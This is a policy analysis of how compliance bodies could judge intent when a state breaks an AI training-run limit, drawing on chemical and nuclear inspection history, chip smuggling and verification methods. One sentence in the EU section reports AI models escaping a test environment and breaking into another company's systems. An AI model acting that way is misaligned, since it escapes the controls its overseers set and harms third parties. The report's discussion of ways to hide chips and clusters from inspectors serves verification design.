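The case for intent did not depend on a confession, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. But the attacks and the government's refusal to answer were stronger evidence of intent together than either was alone. A government that had lost track of old stocks would have had no obvious reason to withhold cooperation from the team investigating their use.

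### The same country after Assad

The OPCW almost completely changed its diagnosis of Syria after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria's obligations had not changed, because a treaty binds the state whoever governs it, and neither had the weapons that the old government had hidden.

In February 2025 Syria's new leaders told the OPCW's Director-General that they would cooperate fully. That October, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), that contrasted "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former regime with the new government's problems. The Council saw those problems as missing documents, lost expertise, poor equipment, a weak economy, armed groups and air strikes on suspected sites. It called on other members to provide money, training and equipment, and allowed Syria to destroy weapons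 where it found them if moving or storing them would be too dangerous.

The Council had evidence for this view besides the new leaders' promises. Syria had given inspectors "unfettered access to sites and personnel", issued visas quickly and helped with security. In early 2026 it handed over 37 boxes of documents. That May, inspectors working with the Syrian authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

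Because the new government had helped the inspectors to look, this find was evidence of cooperation, whereas under Assad it would have been further proof of concealment. Syria added the newly discovered material to its declaration in June, and the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. Inspectors found more suspected equipment in early November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The same agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile later that month (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

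The new government's record is good but not perfect. In January 2026, inspectors visited sites near Aleppo, and 75 undeclared cylinders turned out to be missing from a location Syria had reported to the OPCW. The army opened an investigation and sent the OPCW its preliminary findings. By late May, Syria had also not sent its latest monthly report or its written comments on an assessment of the help it needed. Weak control over scattered sites and overworked officials could plausibly explain these problems, but an inspector who had dealt with Assad's government might still want to know who took the cylinders.

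Disclosure was also unusually easy for Syria's new leaders. Every bomb they reveal is evidence against the government they overthrew, and disclosure brings them foreign money and a better reputation. A government that would have to expose its own officials has much less reason to be open. Syria's case shows that a diagnosis can reverse quickly after a change of government, but it is a poor guide to how a guilty government will behave if it stays in power.

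The penalty was hard to adapt to Syria's new government. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing all three tasks from July 2020. This condition made sense for a government that knew the answers to the inspectors' questions, but the new government first had to search for them and could have failed to meet the condition for years despite doing everything the inspectors asked. In November 2025 the members allowed the Executive Council to consider "any progress made". On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although, as Abdulghany points out, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The members said that this rule change would set no precedent.

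An AI agreement could avoid this improvisation by lifting penalties once a government has taken specified steps that any cooperative government can take. A new government might not know what its predecessor trained or where copies of the model went, but it could open its data centres, hand over the records and let inspectors interview the engineers.

### South Korea and Iran

Nuclear inspection offers a closer comparison, between two governments that both failed to report nuclear work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, has explicit authority to find a state in non-compliance. The Board did so against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 (Dorn and Scott, 2000, *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*). It can also cut off technical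 assistance and refer a case to the UN Security Council.

In 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors also established that South Korean scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. Iran's violations began to become known in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz.

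| | **South Korea** | **Iran** |
|---|---|---|
| **How the main violations came out** | The government reported the laser work under a new inspection agreement | Exiles exposed the plant, and inspectors uncovered more |
| **Undeclared work** | A few laboratory experiments | A centrifuge programme about 18 years old, and uranium imports |
| **Answers to inspectors** | Earlier refusals of visits to laser laboratories, then broad access | Denials that inspectors' samples contradicted, then partial admissions |
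| **Board's decision** | Serious concern in November 2004, but no finding of non-compliance | Finding of non-compliance in September 2005 |

Concealment explains part of the difference. Both governments had failed to report work they should have declared, and South Korea had kept inspectors away from its laser laboratories. But South Korea corrected the record itself once the new agreement required fuller declarations. Iran at first denied testing centrifuges with uranium. When inspectors asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran, they had to wait, and Iran altered the building before they got in. Their samples still contained traces of enriched uranium.

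Scale separates the cases more clearly, although the choice of measure matters. South Korea had made about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium and less than a gram of plutonium, whereas the IAEA estimates that a bomb takes roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium. Some of the uranium was enriched to 77 per cent, close to the level used in weapons, so the experiments would have looked alarming if judged only by enrichment level, but not if judged by the quantity of material or the size of the plant. The small scale makes a hidden weapons programme less likely, but it does not show that South Korea kept the rules, because the duty to report has no exception for small experiments.

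The timing of the Iranian decision suggests that cooperation also mattered. By November 2003 the IAEA had reported most of the violations, but Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections, and the Board did not find it in non-compliance. In August 2005 Iran restarted work on converting uranium. The Board found Iran in non-compliance the following month, mostly for violations it had known about for nearly two years. In the meantime, Iran's behaviour and the prospects for a negotiated settlement had changed.

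Politics is harder to rule out. South Korea was an American ally, and a formal finding would have complicated the talks then under way on North Korea's nuclear weapons. Iran had poor relations with the United States and was losing European support. South Korea's violations were also smaller than Iran's and its government more open, so all four explanations predict what happened. Two cases are too few to show how much each one contributed.

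### When power protects the violator

Other violations help to distinguish missing laws from concealed programmes. Under the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties, small violations have tended to bring consultation and offers of cooperation, even where the text allowed a harsher response. Large ones have more often led to the steps the treaty prescribes. The response has also depended on who committed the violation, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council and their allies have largely escaped punishment.

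The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The other parties asked for plans and progress reports but did not suspend either country's rights. Both countries had declared their stocks and were destroying them under inspection, and the work was slow and costly. These were reasons for patience other than favouritism, and a weaker state that was equally open might have deserved the same treatment.

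No treaty body ever punished the Soviet Union for its huge biological weapons programme, and openness cannot explain this because the country hid the programme. It had joined the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, then deliberately violated it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military origin in 1992.

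Syria's ally Russia also gave it some protection by vetoing several Security Council resolutions on Syria's chemical weapons. The 2021 suspension went ahead because the OPCW's members decide by vote and none has a veto.

A compliance body's silence is therefore weak evidence that a powerful state acted innocently. If a major power carried out the secret run and its allies blocked a finding, other governments would learn more from the inspectors' factual reports than from the lack of a verdict. A formal finding against an unpopular state also needs to be read with caution, because the votes may reflect old quarrels as well as the evidence.

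### Signs of intent

Violators seldom announce their intentions. Dorn and Scott note that North Korea claimed full compliance and offered a series of excuses while it kept inspectors out. Inspectors have therefore had to judge intent from conduct. Similar signs have appeared in several of these cases, but each also has an innocent explanation that inspectors need to check.

| **Sign** | **Example** | **Innocent explanation to check** |
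|---|---|---|
| State forces or laboratories did the work | Syrian air force and sarin | Staff acted without permission, as South Korea said its scientists had |
| Officials denied something they should have known | Iran's centrifuge tests | One ministry did not know what another was doing |
| A site changed after inspectors asked to see it | The workshop in Tehran | Planned building work, looting or a safety problem |
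| The government refused a step that needed little money or skill | Syria's silence about Ltamenah | Secrets unrelated to the violation |
| Outsiders exposed the activity first | Natanz | The government did not know about it |

The last sign is weak on its own, because outsiders would probably expose the hosted run before the small state noticed it. The first is much stronger, but it doesn't show how far up the chain of command the decision went. South Korea's explanation was easier to believe because the experiments were small enough for a few scientists to run with equipment they already had. Nobody could plausibly say the same of an enrichment plant, or of a training run that used thousands of chips at a state-controlled site.

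Inspectors learn more from a denial when they can check it against physical evidence, as they did in Tehran. Data centres also leave evidence, such as power use and chip records, that inspectors could use in the same way. A refusal is most informative when the request is narrow and the government has had enough time and help to meet it, because repeated refusals are then hard to blame on a lack of staff.

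Inspectors and governments can still badly misread such behaviour, as they did in Iraq. In 1990 the head of the IAEA's inspection department called Iraq's cooperation exemplary. Iraq cooperated, but only at the sites it had declared, and the inspectors did not search for others. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme and about 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium.

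By 2003 many governments had made the opposite mistake, concluding that Iraq was still hiding stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had destroyed these weapons in the 1990s, some of them secretly and without proper records, and had then spent years obstructing inspectors. American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion. The obstruction had been deliberate, but it did not prove the violation those governments suspected. A government that keeps inspectors out of a data centre might similarly be hiding a forbidden training run, or only military work that the agreement allows.

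## What would a state need in order to police AI on its territory, and who lacks it?

A compliance body for AI would need to know what enforcement requires, and how much of that the state has, before it draws conclusions from a refusal. Researchers have described the work of enforcement in some detail.

### The abilities an agreement would demand

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a register of AI chip locations, and seven rely on inspectors at data centres. Five would monitor electricity use, and five would make owners report how they use their chips. Only two would make cloud companies check their customers, although this is the most direct way to notice something like the hosted run. This fits the field's focus on secret runs by major powers, which would probably own their chips rather than rent them.

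Koopmanschap and Barten ask only whether each measure is technically possible, and leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles. Overcoming those obstacles may be most of the work for a small state.

| **Ability** | **Law** | **Staff and money** | **Access** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register data centres | A duty on owners to declare their sites and chips | A small office | Building permits and grid connections, to check the declarations |
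| Track chips | A duty to report imports, sales and moves | Customs officers who can recognise an AI server | Serial numbers from the chip maker |
| Enforce customer checks | A duty on cloud companies to identify customers, with fines | Auditors who can trace shell companies | Customer files, which may be abroad |
| Read usage and power records | A right to demand them | Engineers who can interpret them | Billing records, activity logs and electricity meters |
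| Inspect sites | A right of entry without the owner's consent | Inspectors and test equipment | The chips themselves |
| Compel foreign owners to answer | A licence that the state can withdraw | Lawyers | Something the owner needs, such as the power supply |

The budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls, gives a rough idea of what staff would cost. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, BIS asked Congress for $151.9 million to hire 290 agents and at least 40 officers for posts abroad, or about $460,000 a person. At that rate, six specialists would cost about $2.8 million a year. A small state would pay lower salaries, but it would have to compete with cloud companies for people who understand data centres.

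International staff could do some of the policing. In the notes to its draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says an international agency would monitor chips that outsiders rent in member states. The host state would still have to let the agency in and give legal force to its requests.

### Following the hosted run

The small state would first need to know that the data centre exists, and foreign satellites would probably not help. A centre with 2,000 H100s draws roughly 2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify only data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. They cite an image classifier that found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller centres use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

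A government can identify data centers on its territory more easily than an observer relying on satellite images, because each owner needed a building permit and a grid connection. To turn those records into a register, the government needs a law that makes owners declare their chips and an official who compares the declarations with the permits.

Once the run begins, the cloud company's billing records are the most useful evidence. They show that one account has rented 2,000 chips for thirty days, enough to exceed the limit even if the chips ran at only 20 per cent of their rated speed. An official could work this out from the invoice with simple arithmetic and see that the rental needed an explanation. The records would not prove a violation, since the customer might be using the chips to answer questions with a finished model rather than train one.

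Electricity records would be less informative. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores. A data centre's meter reading would also be the same whether one customer used 2,000 chips or forty customers used fifty each. In many countries a private or foreign company runs the grid, so the government might need another law to obtain the records.

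To identify the customer, officials would have to look behind the account name, perhaps to a shell company in the third country. They would then depend on that country's company register or its government's help.

Stopping the run could be harder than the state expects. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that a government may believe it controls a computing system when critical actions depend on a vendor's keys or on facilities abroad. If the cloud company's engineers are in another country and ignore the order, officials can tell the utility to cut the power, which would end the run but also interrupt the work of every other customer in the building.

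| **Party** | **What it is likely to know** | **What it may not know** |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | How many chips it sold, and to whom | Who rents them now |
| Cloud company | Which account has how many chips, and for how long | Who controls the account, and what the work is for |
| Customer | The purpose and size of the run | Perhaps that the host country has a limit |
| Utility | How much power the building uses | Who is using the chips |
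| Small state | That a data centre has a permit and pays tax | That a large run is under way |

A small state may know less about the AI chips on its territory than any of the companies involved. Malaysia may be an example. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own count found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference does not prove smuggling, but a government that tracked chips itself could have made this comparison without relying on an American company's records.

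A host state's advantage over the companies is its legal authority to make them answer. If it has passed the necessary laws, it can demand serial numbers from the chip maker, invoices from the cloud company and meter readings from the utility. It can do this without employing anyone who could design a chip or train a model, so a shortage of AI experts is a weak excuse for never having requested these records.

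### Which states would need these abilities?

A few countries host most of the world's advanced AI computing. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census by Oxford researchers of the AI chips that public cloud companies rent out. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The paper adds that having chips or data on its territory can make a country seem to have more control than it does, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains.

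A country with no AI data centres has no training runs to police, so its lack of inspectors does no harm yet. The lack starts to matter when a foreign company builds a data centre there, and setting up an inspectorate would probably take longer than building it. The census covers only public clouds, so it would miss a private cluster in a country listed as having no AI computing capacity.

The number of states that need an inspectorate depends heavily on the limit set for training runs. Four of the eight proposals specify such a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The middle column below assumes thirty days at the speed of the hosted run.

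| **Limit on a training run** | **H100s needed to reach it** | **Approximate power** |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two proposals) | 1 million | 1,000 megawatts |

Under a limit of 10²⁷, the hosted run would be legal, and very few countries could host a run that broke the limit. Both proposals with that limit also require licences for runs of 10²⁵ or more, but the hosted run would fall below that threshold too. A high limit would spare most small states the expense of enforcement. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so the limit would have to fall over time, and each reduction would require enforcement by more countries with less experience.

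Nobody has a complete list of where the chips are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, as Koopmanschap and Barten report, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips. The totals are also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its worldwide figure by about a million H100-equivalents, enough for 500 clusters like the one in the hosted run.

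### Missing regulators in Europe

Rich states also lack some of these abilities. The EU's AI Act required each member state to name two authorities by 2 August 2025, one to check AI products on the market and another to oversee the organisations that test them. A week before the deadline, most members were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). By March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 members (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026).

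The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, counted again on 17 June 2026. Nine members had named both authorities, twelve had partly completed the process, and six had named neither. Austria and Belgium were among the six, and Germany had only a bill before parliament, while Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania had named both, so money does not explain the pattern. Several governments were waiting for their parliaments to pass a law, which Tallberg would count as limited capacity and others might call a low priority.

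The Commission's AI Office, rather than these national authorities, would supervise the most powerful models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their global turnover. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* finding that tight budgets and staff shortages had hampered enforcement.

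The same article described a legal problem that hiring could not solve. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It was unclear whether the EU could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### American inspectors and smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officers abroad to check that foreign buyers follow the rules. It had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In its 2027 budget request, BIS reported having 25 and asked for more than 65. These officers cover every kind of controlled technology, not just chips. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that its enforcement resources should be "orders of magnitude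 larger" (Ford 2026). Kessler has an interest in a larger budget, but the estimates of smuggling support him.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's newer estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025 is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

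Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips reported missing in indictments and news stories, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips inside China and how much each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement gives some support to the CNAS figure, but the support is not fully independent because the dealer estimate borrows from CNAS's model. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI can place only between 10 and 80 per cent.

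Smuggling depends partly on weak enforcement in other countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) says that much of the trade passes through intermediaries in places with limited enforcement capacity. But the largest known case allegedly began inside the United States. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of equipment. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the three allegedly used false documents and passed audits with dummy equipment. Poor states on the route may well have missed the shipments, but the United States also missed them for a time, despite having the most money and the strongest motive to find them.

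American officials also face the question of whether a failure comes from incapacity or choice. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained that BIS was taking an average of 62 days to process an export licence, up from 38 in 2023, and had added no companies to its main blacklist since October 2025. The Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, had lost about 20 per cent of its staff. Warren asked whether reduced staffing had slowed licensing, whether BIS still attended international export-control meetings and, if not, whether that was due to staffing or "a policy determination". Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but these are the right questions. If a senator has to ask her own government for the answers in writing, a foreign compliance body could hardly work them out from staff numbers.

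### Customer checks in the United States

Many of the largest cloud companies are American, so US rules on customer checks would affect data centres in many other countries. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential for malicious use (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). In the hosted run, such a report could have reached the US government, but not necessarily the small state.

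The proposal has not become a rule, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose entry relies on a copy from March 2025. Export law does not fill the gap, because BIS does not treat the sale of cloud services as an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips. Two members of Congress still considered the gap open in June, when they introduced another bill that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

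Since January 2026, a narrower duty has applied to companies seeking a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China. They must describe how the buyer will check its own customers and list planned remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This duty applies to a particular sale and would not cover the small state's data centre. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers may generally rent chips outside China, subject to some restrictions on users and purposes, and it leaves such rentals out of its smuggling figures. The business arrangement in the hosted run is therefore ordinary today, and only the limit on training would make it a violation.

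### Recording capacity before a dispute

An accused state may prefer to look incapable, so an agreement could record each state's capacity when it joins and update the record every year and whenever a large data centre opens. The following indicators would all be measurable, though outsiders would need a way to audit them.

| **Indicator** | **What it would miss** |
|---|---|
| Legal powers to enter sites, demand records and suspend customers | Whether officials ever use them |
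| Technical staff in post for every 10,000 chips in the country | Their skill, and how much time other duties take |
| Share of imported AI chips that appear in the national register | Chips that smugglers brought in or took out |
| Inspections in which staff compared chips with the register | Unregistered sites, and dummy equipment that nobody switched on |
| Electricity data received from utilities | Sites with their own generators, and clusters too small to stand out |
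| Days needed to identify every customer renting more than 500 chips, in a practice exercise | False identities, and runs that a customer has split between accounts |

Europe's experience suggests that yes-or-no indicators are unreliable. Spain set up a specialised AI agency in 2023, but the Future of Life Institute's table lists the country as only partly ready because its law naming the second authority is still a draft. The table lists Hungary as ready after it gave the main job to a minister. It also lists Denmark as ready under a law in force since August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, stated that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor.

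Budgets can also be a misleading measure of enforcement capacity. Funding for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. But the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. Funded posts may also stay empty.

The practice exercise would probably be the most informative indicator, because it tests the law, the staff and the cloud company's cooperation together. It would also be cheap. The compliance body should send the question without warning, because a government that knew the date could prepare specially for it.

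Suppose the small state had gone through such an exercise a year before the hosted run. It had one data centre on its register, no engineers, and a law that let officials demand billing records. The cloud company took eleven days to answer a request for those records. This result would support the state's later claim that it could not examine what customers were computing. It would also show that, by requesting billing records, the ministry could have learned of a 2,000-chip rental well before the thirty days were over.

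## What evidence separates a hidden training run from one the state failed to notice?

A compliance body can assess only the training runs that someone finds. Most methods for finding them detect buildings, electricity use or chips, so they reveal more about where a run took place than about what the government knew.

### What observers can detect

Satellite images are a natural starting point because analysts can use them without the host state's permission. They become unreliable for data centres below about 10 megawatts, mainly because smaller sites need less conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of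 towers beside a small building stands out. By contrast, 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin because it comes from one study of an image classifier. The classifier missed four sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than published research describes.

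The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Chip ownership gives a much looser upper bound. Of the 4.5 million advanced chips not traced to a particular company, researchers attribute about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace all but roughly a million of them. A single owner with a million H100s would have a thousand times as many as it needed to break the 10²⁴ limit in thirty days.

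A state could also avoid attention by splitting a training run across several sites, as a customer might. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, each of 20 sites would have 5,000 H100s and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government could afford the difference.

A training run can break the 10²⁴ limit on 1 or 2 megawatts, so failing to spot the site from above is not evidence that anyone hid it. A government can hardly overlook a 100-megawatt data centre, which needs land, builders and a major power supply, but it may still not know what one customer computed there.

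### What each source reveals about cause

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes except the cars outside. The images also rarely identify the user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a catalogue entry for one data centre, estimates its capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents and its power at 237 megawatts, but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site might not show who uses it.

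Old images could still help determine whether the government hid the run or failed to notice it. They might show that a military checkpoint or a second power line appeared shortly before the run began, which would be hard to explain if the government knew nothing about the site.

Power records cannot identify users either, but the source of the power may reveal more than the amount about whether the state hid the run or failed to notice it. Any company can buy generators, but only a government could supply a naval reactor. Scher and Thiergart point out that these reactors produce tens to hundreds of megawatts, enough for a hidden cluster.

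Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories need monitoring and most data centres contain no AI chips. A chip register shows who last declared the chips and where. When inspectors find chips missing, they know the register is wrong but not whether a thief, the owner or a ministry is responsible.

New chips could also report their own location. Several servers would send signals to a chip, and its reply times would limit how far it could be from each server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Extraction takes skill and planning, so neglect cannot explain an extracted key, but a smuggler might have extracted it rather than the state.

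*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways to hide undeclared chips from inspectors in a data centre: placing them in ordinary server rooms, in areas that supposedly contain no chips, or in secret rooms, or moving them during the inspection. Where inspectors find the chips matters, because a clerical error could explain a few extra chips on an ordinary rack but not a secret room.

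Baker and colleagues describe tools for checking how chips have been used. Some chips could keep a secure record of their work, while separate devices could copy the data passing between chips or measure their power use. If a cluster used more electricity than its declared work required, or took suspiciously long to finish it, inspectors would have reason to look for an undeclared job. Many of these tools do not exist yet, and even a complete record of the job would not show which officials knew about it.

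Witnesses might help distinguish the two cases. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about an undeclared cluster: engineers, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, finance staff, and the officials who ordered or coordinated the violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds local residents. If the state failed to notice the run, most of these witnesses would still exist, but nobody in government would have ordered it, though an official might have asked for inspectors and received no answer. Investigators should therefore interview civil servants as well as engineers.

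Large AI projects usually have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini. But a state could restrict a secret run to a much smaller, carefully vetted group, and AI could take over some of the engineers' work. Rewards for whistleblowers also tempt people to lie, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the allegation.

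Some of the best evidence of what officials knew may come from foreign spies. Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an international agency would rely mainly on intelligence from member states. A rival state that wants the violation ruled deliberate could share only the intercepted messages that support that finding. The compliance body would need to check such material against evidence it collected itself.

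### What ignorance and intent would each predict

Most signs of concealment show that somebody hid the run, but not whether it was the customer, the data centre's owner or the government. Inspectors therefore need to ask whether the concealment required the state's help. A customer can rent chips under a false name and an owner can delete records, but only the government can post soldiers at the gate or grant an exemption from the national register.

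It also helps to ask whether the failure is general or selective. A ministry short of staff will probably have poor records for every data centre in the country. If only one site's records are poor, a staff shortage is a weak explanation.

No compliance body has yet investigated a forbidden training run, so the table contains predictions rather than findings.

| **Evidence** | **If the state failed to notice** | **If the state hid the run** |
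|---|---|---|
| Owner and guards | Private owner, commercial guards, ordinary permits | State owner or soldiers, with special exemptions |
| Chip purchases | Commercial orders, or smuggling that also evaded customs | Public money behind a shell company, or help from customs |
| Declarations | Missing for many sites | False for this site, although officials had the correct facts |
| Cooling and power | Standard equipment in plain view | Expensive changes whose only use is concealment |
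| Activity logs | Poor for every customer | Altered or missing for this run only |
| Treatment of inspectors | Confusion about who can admit them | Delays while staff move equipment |
| Use of the model | The customer uses or sells it | A government agency planned for it before the run |
| After notification | Attempts to stop the run, perhaps clumsy ones | The run continues, or officials warn the customer |

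Chip purchases are ambiguous evidence because smugglers deceive governments too. Forged export papers show that the buyer intended to break the rules, but if customs officers accepted the papers, the state may have been fooled. Financial records could reveal more. If a defence budget paid for the chips through two shell companies, somebody in government probably knew what the chips were for.

A missing declaration is weaker evidence of concealment than a false one, because a state can simply forget to file a form. But the compliance body also has to trace where a false statement originated, by comparing the company's internal records, the company's report to its government, and the government's report to the compliance body. If the company had 2,000 chips but reported 500, and the government passed on that figure, the government may have been careless or understaffed. If the company reported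 2,000 and the government changed the number to 500, the lie came from the government.

Even a plainly false statement may have nothing to do with hiding a training run. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found from satellite images that parts of the foundations were unfinished that month and that the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have defined "steel structures" differently or exaggerated its progress for publicity.

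Unusual engineering can be good evidence of concealment when it makes no commercial sense. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of training with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a faulty connection by hand, which is very hard to do inside a sealed container under the sea. Teague and colleagues conclude that such a large underwater site would make sense only if its owner cared more about concealment than about cost or performance.

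A violator would probably choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building. Evidence from these sites is less clear, because equipment may be kept out of sight for practical reasons. In hot, dry countries such as the UAE, for example, owners may put substations indoors to control their temperature. Inspectors should compare a suspicious building with similar local ones before treating it as a disguise.

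Gaps in the activity logs are easier to interpret when inspectors can compare customers. If the small state's cloud company automatically deletes every customer's logs after two weeks, the loss of the hosted run's logs would be almost no evidence of intent. If the company normally keeps logs for a year and only this customer's are missing, somebody probably deleted them. To blame the government, inspectors would still need evidence that officials ordered the deletion, or that they knew about it and protected the company.

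Any delay in admitting inspectors should also be compared with how long other officials wait. In a small state, inspectors might wait three days at the gate because no law establishes who can let them in. If tax inspectors and fire officers normally wait just as long, the delay is weak evidence of intent. If everyone else gets in within an hour, the delay is more suspicious, especially if trucks leave the site during those three days.

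A government's use of the finished model is strong evidence of intent if the government was involved before training began. An intelligence agency that buys access months after the run might not know how the developer trained the model. But if the agency set the model's requirements or reserved a budget for it before the run, the government could not easily claim that it learned of the run only afterwards.

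The government's behaviour after notification is useful evidence because the compliance body knows exactly what it told the government and when. An incapable government may fail to stop the run, but its efforts should leave traces, such as an order to the cloud company, a call to the electricity utility or a request for foreign help. Once training has finished, a guilty government loses little by shutting down the cluster because it already has the model. Handing over every copy of the model and the records of who received them would be a more demanding test.

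### Innocent explanations for secrecy

A defence ministry may keep inspectors out of a data centre that contains no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that a duty to open every medium-sized data centre would cover sites that run classified government networks. They also recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, because inspections there would be much harder. If a state has not followed that advice, inspectors could start with a limited request, such as checking whether one building contains AI chips. Military secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse such a request than to refuse a search of the whole base.

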